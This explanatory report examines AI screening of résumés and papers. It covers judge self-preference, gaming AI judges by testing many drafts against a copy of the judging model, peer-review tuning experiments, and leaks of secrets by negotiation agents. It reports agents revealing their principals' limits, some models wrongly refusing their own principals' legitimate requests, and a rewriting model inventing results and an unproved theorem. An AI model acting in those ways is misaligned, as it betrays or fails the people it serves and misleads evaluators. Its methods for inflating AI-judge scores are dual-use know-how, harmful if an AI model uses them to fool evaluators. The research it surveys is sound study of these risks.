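*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation, suggests otherwise. It matched 100 real ICLR submissions with 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. In an updated version with 2026 models as reviewers, GPT-5.5 scored the AI papers 0.33 points higher on average than the real ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.17 higher and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.14 higher. The DeepSeek reviewer was therefore not the most generous, which fits a preference shared across models better than favouritism towards a model's own family.

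Thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science then compared 15 of the 100 pairs, two annotators to a pair, without knowing who had written each paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of the judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%. However, the researchers had chosen the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers favoured the AI paper most, by about 0.8 points. Reviewers are most likely to have made mistakes on pairs with extreme scores, so the disagreement is weak evidence about the other 85. With only 30 judgments, the preference for human papers could also easily be due to chance.

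The AI papers also contained predicted results, because running real experiments would have cost too much. The writing model made these predictions under a cap meant to stop it from claiming larger improvements than the matched human paper. A side test is more useful for job applicants. In it, an LLM reworded human papers without changing their content, and their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when it had polished 40% of the text. The gain came from wording alone, but it is not necessarily bias, since people may also find the polished text clearer.

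Sharma and colleagues studied real reviews in which people decided the scores, while Li, Gu and colleagues simulated reviews by AI alone. The two results are compatible if human reviewers correct some of what their software suggests. A product that sorts three hundred résumés before anyone reads them is closer to the simulation.

### Why a judge might favour its own text

Researchers have proposed two main causes. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed self-recognition, which both remedies tested by Xu and colleagues were meant to counter. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) argued instead that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. An LLM generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and its own writing consists largely of words it rates as probable. On this account, a human who wrote like the model would get the same benefit.

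Several findings support predictability as the explanation, or at least show that a judge needn't recognise its own text to have this preference. In the four-family study by Awuni and colleagues, no judge saw its own text, yet each favoured answers from related models. When the researchers controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. This does not prove that predictability causes the preference, because good answers may also be predictable, and a smaller family effect remained.

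Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether the judges in their preference-leakage experiments could recognise the answers they favoured. The judges favoured small models trained on their own writing, but when asked to identify those models' answers, their accuracy was about the same as chance. A simple classifier could tell three such models apart 82% of the time, so the answers did have a recognisable style. Rewriting the answers to neutralise that style cut the bias between the GPT and Gemini judges roughly in half, from 17.5% to 9%. The judges were apparently responding to features whose source they couldn't identify.

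*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without any prose to judge. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then scored their own and one another's picks. Seven of the ten gave their own picks higher marks. Most of this reflected real differences in quality, since other judges liked the same sets. The researchers found no self-preference after they adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks.

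They then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own than when told it was another model's, whether or not the label was true. Belief about authorship can therefore bias a judge even when the content cannot. But when Ansari and colleagues showed judges the name of the model behind each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Perhaps a model's name is a weaker cue than the words "your own".

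For Ruth, predictability is the more relevant cause because nothing in the request indicates to the screening model that it wrote her résumé. The label effect would matter more in a product that drafts a text and scores it within the same conversation.

### Whether a different judge solves the problem

To avoid giving an advantage to users of one chatbot, the haulage company could choose a judge unrelated to that chatbot, but it is hard to know which models are unrelated. The index that Li, Sun and colleagues used helps to show why. It compares how two judges rate the same pair of small models, each trained on the writing of one judge. If each judge gave the model trained on its own writing 60% of the wins, and the other judge gave that model only 40%, the index would be 20%.

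In one test, one model trained on the judge's writing, and a second trained on the first model's writing. The index for the second model was 19.3%, or 22.3% when the second round used different questions. Both figures are close to the 23.6% for a judge's own writing and well above the 8.9% for two models of one series. A model trained on another's output can thus be more closely related to it than two models sold under one name are to each other. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so an employer can't reliably tell from the brand whether a judge is independent.

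In the same experiments, switching the judge between GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, which come from different developers, made almost no difference, and the index was close to zero. This means that the two judges agreed in how they treated the two trainees, but they weren't necessarily impartial, because two judges with the same bias would also agree.

A mixed panel of judges does somewhat better than a single judge. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families by majority vote and found less self-preference and equal or better accuracy, but some bias remained. The improvement came mainly from including good judges and less from the variety of families. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel of four. Not all of that difference is favouritism, since dropping one family from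 the balanced panel changed between 2% and 13% of outcomes.

Ansari and colleagues found that, among current models, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it is not evidence of a separate family effect. With only two models per family, the study could not separate a preference for the other model in the family from a preference for one's own text.

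Using an unrelated model as the judge would do little to help applicants who wrote without AI, because in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, other models favoured AI text nearly as much as the model that wrote it did.

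## Tuning an application to the model that will judge it

Ruth asked her chatbot for one new version of her résumé and used it. She could instead have asked for ten, had the chatbot score each one as a recruiter might, and submitted the one with the highest score. If the haulage company's screening product runs on the same model, she would be testing her drafts on the model that will judge her application. This would work even against a judge with no self-preference, because every judge makes mistakes and an applicant who tries many versions can look for mistakes in her favour.

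### When a change is worth making

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name of strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled it as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects each applicant. "Contestant" sees the rule and may change the application from *x* to *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant chooses the *y* with the highest value of

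*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

An applicant who moves from rejection to acceptance gains 2. A rejected applicant therefore makes the lowest-cost change that wins acceptance if it costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. Similarly, if the judge gives scores, an applicant keeps changing the application as long as the next gain in score is worth more than the next change costs.

In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a school might want to use the number of books in a child's home to decide admissions, because it predicts success at school. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the number then predicts much less. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it.

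Jury can anticipate the changes and raise the required score. Suppose the haulage company wants everyone who deserves at least 50 points, and any applicant can easily add up to 10 points by rewording. If the company requires 60, it can still shortlist the right people. But someone who deserves 55 must now reword their application to make a shortlist they would have made without rewording if everyone had applied honestly and the required score had stayed at 50. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) draws attention to this burden on people who were qualified, and identifiable as qualified, from the start.

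### Improving the applicant or only the score

In this game, Jury is right when its verdict matches what Contestant originally deserved, so every change counts as gaming. Real applicants have more options. Ruth could take a payroll course, which would raise her score and make her a better bookkeeper. She could replace a vague sentence about payroll with a clear one, which would make her score more accurate but wouldn't make her better at the job. Or she could swap one clear, true sentence for another that the model happens to score higher, which would tell the company nothing new.

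Only the last of these changes is pure inflation. The company sees the same higher number in all three cases.

### What a private copy of the judge is worth

Hardt and colleagues assume that Contestant knows the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) instead has Jury keep the rule private, so Contestant has to estimate it from examples. Most job applicants have even less information, since one rejection email reveals almost nothing about how the employer scores résumés. But a chatbot that runs on the judge's model gives Ruth a near copy of the rule, which she can consult as often as she likes without the company noticing.

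A simple model shows how much this copy is worth. Suppose the judge's score for each version of the résumé is

score = true quality + error

Ruth writes *n* versions, has her private copy score them, and submits the one with the highest score. If all the versions are equally good, the judge will on average overrate the one she submits by

expected inflation = *r* × *s* × *m*(*n*)

Here *s* is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the judge's errors, *r* is the correlation between the copy's errors and the judge's, and *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula holds because the version that scores highest on the copy has, on average, a copy error *m*(*n*) standard deviations above zero. The judge's error on that version is then, on average, *r* times as many standard deviations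 above zero, and each standard deviation of the judge's error equals *s* points.

For ten versions, *m*(*n*) is about 1.54. If the judge's errors have a typical size of 0.5 points, Ruth gains 1 × 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 points by using a perfect copy of the judge. She gains 0.23 points by using a model whose errors correlate at only 0.3 with the judge's. The table also includes a correlation of 0.65, which is about what Kim and colleagues found between the résumé ratings of models from different companies.

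| Versions tested | *m*(*n*) | Inflation if *r* = 1 | If *r* = 0.65 | If *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.05 | 0.49 |

An applicant gains more from testing ten versions of an application on the judge's own model than from testing a thousand on a weakly related one. But versions are easy to produce, and if the correlation between the two models is 0.65, the applicant can make up for using the wrong model by testing a hundred.

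The formula assumes that the versions are equally good and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Ten slight rewordings of one paragraph will have similar errors, so they count as fewer than ten versions. The formula also requires a correlation across different versions of one application, whereas the 0.65 comes from comparing different candidates.

Scores from two copies of the same model won't reach a correlation of 1, because each copy's scores vary from run to run. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had four open-weight models review scientific papers three times each, and for 40.5% of the papers the three scores were not all the same. Ruth can average several scores from her copy, but that won't remove the noise in the judge's score. The screening vendor's own prompt will lower the correlation further.

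The error size of 0.5 is only an illustration and may be too high for hiring. In tests by Pagan and colleagues, the best writing model gained only 0.12 points on average when the judges could see a CV as well as a cover letter. If the errors Ruth can exploit are typically about 0.1 points, testing ten versions on a perfect copy of the judge gains her about 0.15 points.

### Pushing a score too far

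The formula holds quality constant, so it can't show quality getting worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that quality can also fall. They trained scoring models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judgment, and then optimised an LLM's answers to score well with an imitation. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimisation the imitation's score kept rising while the larger model's levelled off and then fell. The scores diverged less when the imitation was larger or had more training data.

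Later researchers have found a similar weakness in general-purpose LLMs used as judges. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, cites studies that used a judge's scores to find text that would score higher. The gains carried over to other judges, but human ratings did not rise to match.

### Score gains in peer review

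The best recent evidence on tuning comes from experiments on scientific papers, which are easier to obtain than job applications. In all the experiments below, an LLM revised the papers and AI judges scored them, so the gains are known to hold only for AI judges.

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstracts of 100 papers: 40 rejected by ICLR, 40 rejected by a conference for AI-generated research, and 20 from the journal *Nature Communications*. The abstract is about 3.5% of the text of a conference paper. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each reviewed every paper eight times before the change and eight times after. Tuning the abstract of a ten-page conference paper took about five minutes and about one dollar, so what Hardt and colleagues call the cost of a change had fallen almost to zero.

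An attempt succeeded if it raised the average rating by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level. Taking the best of three kinds of rewritten abstract, the researchers succeeded with about 38% of the 80 rejected papers. On a ten-point scale, those papers gained an average of 1.31 points from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT-5.4 Mini. The success rate was above 50% for papers the judge had first rated below 4, and below 30% for borderline papers.

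These averages leave out the papers on which the attempt failed. If those papers' scores did not change, the average gain across all 80 papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT. With three attempts per paper, up to about 14% of papers might have passed the test by chance alone, well below the observed 38%. The result for journal papers is weaker. Only four of the 20 passed with Gemini and one with GPT-5.4 Mini, and chance alone would produce one in 20.

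Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested whole papers in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They chose 60 ICLR 2026 submissions at random and had an LLM rewrite each one in a single pass, after showing it an AI review of the original. They tried all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two writing models and three judges. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

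GPT judges tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, which Baumann and colleagues link to self-preference. But both writing models were GPT models, so the GPT judges may instead have been easier to sway whichever model did the writing.

When the researchers inspected five rewritten papers that had gained a point or more, they found mostly stylistic changes, but one paper now contained invented experimental results and another had a new theorem without a proof. The 0.45-point gain therefore rewards both style and false content, which are separate problems that an evaluator should worry about.

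In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) set stricter limits and reported larger gains. They used more than 500 recent preprints and allowed no changes to experiments, figures, equations or numerical results. After up to eight rounds of feedback from the judge, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of ten, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

Their comparison of methods suggests that selection matters a lot. On a subset of papers with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, a single rewrite gained 0.33 points. Eight rounds of revision gained 0.90 when the system did not use reviews to choose between versions, and 1.53 when it responded to each review and kept only the versions that did better. The methods also differed in other ways, but their gains fall in the order the formula predicts.

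Even with these limits, some of the content changed. Three human annotators compared 30 pairs of original and tuned papers without knowing which was which, and judged that 20 pairs had the same scientific content. Experimental setups scored 1.93 out of 2 for sameness, but conclusions and main claims scored 0.97. Yang and colleagues treat this as a difference in framing. A reader who relies on a paper's conclusions might disagree, because making a stronger claim from the same evidence changes the paper's substance.

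Hatzel and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the largest of these experiments, which used 984 submissions to the reviewing system of the main conferences on language processing. After ten rounds of cosmetic edits, 36% of papers scored higher and 22% scored lower. Much of this was noise, since 27% rose and 28% fell when the judge reviewed the unedited papers again. They also tried instructions adapted from those of Baumann and colleagues, without the parts that might invite new content. The effect was then not significant at their threshold of 0.001 (*p* = 0.012).

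Two features of the experiment may explain the difference. The judge was a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, and each round built on the last whether or not the score had risen, so nobody picked the best of several versions. An applicant who revises without picking the best version loses most of the advantage the formula describes.

### How well the gains carry over to other judges

Yang and colleagues also took papers tuned on one model and had another model judge them. The table shows the average gain in points.

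| Final judge | Tuned on Claude Sonnet 4 | Tuned on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tuned on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Papers gained an average of 1.42 points when the tuning model and the judge were the same, and 0.88 when they differed. With every judge, the papers tuned on that judge gained the most. For the two Claude judges, tuning on the other Claude model worked nearly as well, while tuning on GPT-5-mini produced 41% of the gain from tuning on the judge itself in one case and 11% in the other. The choice of tuning model mattered less when GPT-5-mini was the judge, and papers tuned on a Claude model kept 66% to 84% of the gain.

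Tuning therefore works better when the same model tunes and judges the paper, but it also works when the models differ. Some of the advantage may come from self-preference, because the model that tuned each paper also wrote the new text.

Changing the judge's prompt did little to reduce the gains from tuning. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the same tuned papers under the guidelines of two other conferences, which use a scale from 1 to 6. Scores rose by 0.60 and 0.53 points, or 12% and 11% of the scale's range, compared with 13% under the original guidelines. If this holds for hiring, a vendor that adds its own scoring instructions to a popular model does little to stop applicants from tuning their applications to that model.

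Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested other prompts and the larger models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tuned abstracts generally succeeded less often with an unfamiliar judge, but the successful ones gained about as much as they did with a familiar one. Gemini models gave larger gains than GPT models as final judges, whichever model had done the tuning.

### Effects on human decisions

No study described here shows that tuning an application persuades human decision-makers. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could turn some rejections into acceptances, but they did not test this on people. Wang and colleagues conclude that evidence that manipulation changes official decisions is still limited.

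The nearest evidence concerns reviewers' use of AI. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025), as summarised by Wang and colleagues, estimates that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. Papers that received an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers, or 4.9 points higher if they were borderline. The study had to infer which reviewers used AI, and it did not examine whether authors had tuned their papers. Its results suggest that modest leniency in AI-assisted reviews can affect decisions, especially close ones.

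The effect also depends on how the evaluator uses the AI's output. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI attached an AI review to each of 22,977 papers but had the system give no score or recommendation. An author who tuned a paper to the AI could therefore gain only if the text of the review influenced the people weighing it. At the haulage company, nobody reads the résumés at the bottom of the list, so the score alone decides those applications, and an inflated score can help an applicant without anyone being persuaded by it.

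### When tuning is real improvement

Defenders of tuning can reply that good editing has always meant showing a draft to a critical reader, fixing what the reader found unclear, and repeating. AI feedback can serve the same purpose. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 57.4% of 308 researchers rated GPT-4's comments on their papers as helpful or very helpful. If Ruth's tenth version explains her payroll work better than her first, the company should prefer to read it.

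The formula can take this into account if the versions differ in quality. Let *t* be the typical size of those differences, and suppose the copy's errors are as large as the judge's. Choosing the version with the highest score on the copy then gives

expected real gain = *m*(*n*) × *t*² / √(*t*² + *s*²)

expected inflation = *m*(*n*) × *r* × *s*² / √(*t*² + *s*²)

With ten versions and both *t* and *s* at 0.5, the actual quality of Ruth's résumé rises by 0.54 points, whoever judges it. A judge identical to her copy overrates the résumé by another 0.54 points, while a judge with a correlation of 0.3 overrates it by 0.16.

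So a first check is to give both versions to an unrelated judge. Any part of the gain that disappears was probably inflation. The part that remains could still come from an error that all LLMs share, so the gains that carried over in Yang and colleagues' experiment don't prove that the papers had improved.

A second way to check for inflation is to compare how much each score changed. In the experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than the rating for presentation. This suggests inflation, because a better abstract might help a reader see why a paper matters but can't make the methods sounder.

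An evaluator can also weaken a paper's substance and see whether the score falls. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych (2026), who made 391 edits that broke the scientific support for a paper's claims and 540 that left it intact. The automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two. If a score doesn't fall when the science gets worse, a rise in that score is poor evidence that the science has improved. The judges tested by Yang and colleagues were somewhat more sensitive to substance, since scores for papers with real gaps in their experiments stopped rising at about 5.0 to 5.5 out of 10.

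The most direct evidence would come from experts who rate both versions without knowing which is which, and Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study. Hiring allows another test, because applicants go on to do the work. The haulage company could give a payroll exercise to applicants who received the same score, some with tuned résumés and some without. If the two groups do equally well, tuning has helped good bookkeepers show what they can do. If those with tuned résumés do worse, the difference measures how much tuning inflated their scores.

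## How information can pass from one side to the other

An applicant who tests drafts on a copy of the judging model learns its general tendencies, which are the same for every user. In a leak, by contrast, something that one side told its assistant in confidence reaches the other side. Using the same model through separate accounts doesn't cause a leak by itself, because using a model doesn't change its parameters. The information needs another route, such as an agent that talks to both sides, a common database or a shared store of recent requests.

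### A salary negotiation with one assistant

Suppose Ruth later applies to be the haulage company's finance manager. She would accept a salary of 95,000, the company would pay up to 120,000, and both have told the same assistant their limits. Any salary between the limits leaves both sides better off than no deal. The 25,000 between them is the surplus, and the salary *p* divides it:

Ruth's gain = *p* − 95,000

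company's gain = 120,000 − *p*

| What happens | Salary | Ruth's gain | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither limit leaks | Anywhere from 95,000 to 120,000, depending on how each side bargains | 0 to 25,000 | The rest |
| The company learns Ruth's limit | About 95,000 | About 0 | About 25,000 |
| Ruth learns the company's limit | About 120,000 | About 25,000 | About 0 |
| The assistant splits the difference | 107,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 |

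The two leaks are worst cases, in which the informed side offers exactly the other side's limit and refuses to move, and the other side accepts.

Ruth engaged the assistant to get her the highest salary it could, and the company engaged it to hire her for as little as possible. Neither asked it to settle the matter as an arbitrator, who might well choose the even split. If Ruth would have reached 112,000 by bargaining, the split costs her 4,500. An adviser loyal to Ruth and free to use the company's limit would tell her to hold out for nearly 120,000, and one loyal to the company would tell it to offer little more than 95,000. One assistant can't do its best for both, and a lawyer in the same position would also owe each side a duty of confidence.

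Splitting the difference also rewards whoever is less honest with the assistant. If Ruth overstates her minimum as 105,000, the midpoint rises to 112,500. If the company also understates its limit as 100,000, the two figures no longer overlap, and the assistant finds no possible deal even though the true figures leave a surplus of 25,000.

### Leaks without quotation

The even split can also reveal both sides' secret limits. If Ruth knows that the assistant always recommends the midpoint, she can work out the company's limit from the recommendation and her own minimum (2 × 107,500 − 95,000 = 120,000). The company can work out hers in the same way. Either side can then reject the recommendation and bargain knowing the other's limit.

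Ordinary advice can have the same effect. Suppose Ruth asks whether 115,000 is too much, and the assistant, knowing the company can pay 120,000, encourages her to ask for it. She has learned something about the company's budget, even though the assistant never gave a number. She would also learn something if the assistant refused to answer only when her figure was close to the limit. The assistant could avoid this by answering as if it had never seen the limit, but it would then be withholding the most useful fact it has from Ruth while advising her.

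*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls one version of this problem "posture". In its example, an agent selling a used car tells the buyer that the seller seems "pretty motivated". The remark weakens the seller's position even if the agent never mentions the secret minimum price.

A series of offers can also reveal a limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) describes an insurance buyer with a secret budget of $3,000, whose agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a limit near $3,000. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets from $2,000 to $8,000 and trained three kinds of prediction model to estimate the budget from the offers. The models' estimates were within about $300 of the true budget in 82% to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle of the range.

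Adding random noise to the offers cut the success rate to between 33% and 40%, and reduced the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 97% to 90%. Real negotiators would probably be harder to predict than the simulated ones, who raised their offers along a fixed curve that ended at their budget. Noise may offer less protection against prediction models trained on noisy offers, because the models tested were trained only on offers without noise.

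### How well agents keep one side's secrets

A secret can leak even if the two sides don't share a system. An agent that works only for Ruth still has to talk to the company, and it may say too much. Two 2026 studies measured how often this happens and how much harm it does.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark of 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and private sales. The agent under test receives its principal's limit, some private facts and rules about when to ask permission. The principal and the counterparty both follow fixed rules, so every agent faces the same situation. If the agent states its limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and doesn't change its offer again.

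Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the negotiations. Depending on the model, the agent disclosed its principal's limit in 2% to 80% of the negotiations. With 16 of the 17 models, the agent stated the limit more often than it agreed to terms beyond it. One agent asked for a $165 credit on an internet bill but added that its client would complain to the authorities unless she got at least $145, which was the amount she received.

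Liu measured the effect of a disclosure using a simple rule-based agent that negotiated carefully and revealed nothing. On average it won 70% of the available surplus, the range between the principal's limit and the best terms a faithful agent could reach. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced the agent's share to zero. In Ruth's negotiation, if the best reachable salary were 120,000, the same change would lower her pay from 112,500 to 95,000.

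Liu also added such a sentence to the messages of two small LLMs. In negotiations that ended in agreement both with and without the sentence, and where the agent had not already revealed its limit, the agent lost 30% to 32% of the available surplus when the sentence was added. These losses were against an unusually ruthless opponent. Liu cites other research in which LLM counterparties often failed to exploit a limit they had learned.

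In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured leaks by how much a listener could infer. After the agent replied to the other party, a second model that had not seen the principal's private facts tried to reconstruct them from the conversation. A judge model then scored how much the second model had recovered, giving more weight to more damaging facts. A separate score measured how far the reply advanced the principal's task.

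The researchers trained three small open models to leak less. For each situation, each model wrote several replies, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A reply's score was its task score minus half its leakage, so a model could not score well just by saying nothing. The table gives both measures as percentages.

| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Task score before | Task score after |
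|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3 | Not trained | 65.8 | Not trained |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | Not trained | 65.0 | Not trained |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 5.6 | 58.1 | 62.8 |
| Marin-8B | 56.6 | 13.0 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 19.0 | 52.5 | 59.5 |

These percentages are per reply, and a negotiation contains many replies. Training reduced leakage much more reliably than instructions did. A prompt that asked the model to reason about loyalty before replying roughly halved Llama's leakage but left Marin's unchanged and slightly raised Claude Opus 4.8's. The trained models' remaining leaks came mostly from over-explaining, where the agent supported a legitimate request with a private fact that nobody had asked for. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers replaced the listener with a model from another developer. They also checked whether the trained agents had started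 lying instead, and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of replies, about the same rate as before training.

Li and Shi had been less optimistic about training. They tested 13 models in conversations where a counterparty pressed for secrets and the principal also made ordinary requests. Nine failed in no more than about 20% of runs, while three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused their own principal's legitimate requests. Those three leaked in 3% of runs, compared with 12% for the nine. Both a prompt with loyalty rules and a form of training reduced one kind of failure but increased the other, and Li and Shi argue that this trade-off is a structural limit.

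Huang and colleagues' results are evidence against a fixed limit, since their models both leaked less and served the principal better. Their trained Qwen3-4B also improved on Li and Shi's test, where wrongful refusals fell from 41.7% to 11.1% but leaks fell only from 12.0% to 10.2%.

### One agent with both sides' secrets

In all of these experiments, the agent serves one side and can often protect it by saying less. An agent that serves both sides has a harder task, because when it withholds information from the company for Ruth's sake, it is also withholding it from a party it serves. The leak rates above therefore shouldn't be used as estimates for such an agent.

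If an LLM's context (the text it has received so far) includes messages from both sides, Ruth's limit can influence anything the assistant writes to the company, even about something else. An operator can give each side a separate context, but then the assistant can't search for a deal that suits both, which is the main reason to share a context.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports the closest test with real people. Pairs of participants negotiated the sale of a web domain over text chat. In one group, after each pair had reached an agreement, a GPT-4.1 agent interviewed each side privately. A second GPT-4.1 agent then read both interviews and proposed a revised agreement, which took effect only if both sides accepted it.

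Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and added terms on things like payment, timing and the transfer of the domain. Participants in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in a control group. Some of that difference may come from the attention of being interviewed, since the control group had no interview.

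Yang and Nyarko did not measure whether the proposals gave away what either side had confided. The proposals easily could have, since a seller might infer from a proposal for a quick transfer that the buyer has a deadline. But the parties had already settled the price, so the seller could no longer use the deadline to demand more money. The experiment supports using one assistant to improve a deal after the main bargain, but it provides little evidence about an assistant that hears both sides' salary limits before they have agreed on a salary.

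*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured leaks from a single agent that serves several people, although those people were not bargaining with one another. In the experiment, 26 models controlled access to confidential records such as a salary database. Some simulated users had permission to see the records, and some of those without permission pretended to have it. The models were scored separately on refusing unauthorised requests and on helping people who had permission.

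GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helpfulness, so it also withheld a lot of information from people entitled to it. GLM-5.3 had the best balance, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness. Privacy generally declined as conversations went on, so a short test can make a shared assistant look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

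These agents had a clear list of who could see what. Ruth's assistant would have no such simple rule, because it would have to keep the company's limit from her while helping the company reach a deal with her. To test this directly, researchers could give one agent both limits, have it advise both sides over many rounds, and compare the resulting salaries with those that two separate agents reach.

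### Shared records and vendor staff

A leak can also happen when two separate products draw on the same records. Suppose a vendor sells résumé help to job seekers and a recruiting assistant to employers, and stores both products' data in one database. If the recruiting assistant can search the whole database, an employer who asks about Ruth's salary expectations might be shown a conversation in which she told the résumé tool she would take 95,000. This can happen only if someone makes a mistake in the access rules or decides to combine the data.

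A company can benefit from a candidate's private data without seeing it. On a job platform that serves both sides, a candidate named Ruth might lower the minimum salary in her job search after several rejections. If the platform's software uses that change when it suggests what the company should offer, the company may offer her less. Ruth would have no easy way to tell, because a low offer could have other causes.

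Vendor staff could also pass information from one customer to the other if they can open both accounts, for example to fix a fault or investigate abuse. They may have a reason to do so, such as a sales target or a friend at the haulage company. A similar worry arose when the US insurer UnitedHealth bought a company that processed rival insurers' claims.

Both routes follow from how a vendor might organise its products and staff. The experiments described here do not test either one, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such leaks happen.

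### Training on users' conversations

Developers can also use conversations to train later models. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on what individuals write to ChatGPT unless they opt out. It doesn't train on conversations in ChatGPT's Temporary Chat mode. Unless business customers choose to share their data, it also doesn't train on data from its business products or its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

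Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) set out similar terms for Claude. Individual users, including Pro and Max subscribers, choose whether Anthropic may train on their new and resumed conversations. If they agree, Anthropic may keep those conversations for five years instead of 30 days. The change doesn't apply to business customers or to the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Wheeler (2025) points out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic previously trained on such conversations only if users turned the setting on, and that users now have to turn it off. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that under the policy in force since January 2026, Anthropic may train on conversations flagged for safety review or submitted as feedback, even if the user has opted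 out.

Under these defaults, Ruth's conversation with a consumer chatbot may become training data unless she changes a setting. The product that screens her application uses the API, so the company's criteria and scores stay out of training unless a business customer chooses to share them. Any information that passes between the sides through training will therefore mostly go from applicants to a model that employers also use.

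Even so, training is an unlikely way for one applicant's secret to reach one employer. Researchers have extracted passages of training data from language models, but a model is much more likely to memorise text repeated many times than a salary that Ruth mentioned once. A model trained on her conversation would probably come out after the company had filled the post. More realistically, thousands of conversations about pay could teach a model what bookkeepers in general will accept. That could help an employer better estimate the lowest workable offer, even if no individual's secret had leaked.

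A promise not to train on data doesn't by itself stop a vendor from storing the data, letting staff read it or retrieving it for another product. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also don't determine what the screening vendor does with the résumés it collects, because that vendor has its own terms.

### Traces in shared caches

When many requests to a model begin with the same text, the provider can save the model's calculations for that text and reuse them. This is called prompt caching, and it makes replies faster and cheaper, but it can also leak information. If customers share a cache, one customer can send some text and see whether the reply starts unusually quickly. A fast reply suggests that another customer recently sent a request beginning with the same text.

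Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a long string of random letters from one account, then used another account to send a string with the same first 95% and timed the reply. Seven providers, including OpenAI for one of its models, shared a cache among all their customers. The researchers warned the providers, and at least five made changes.

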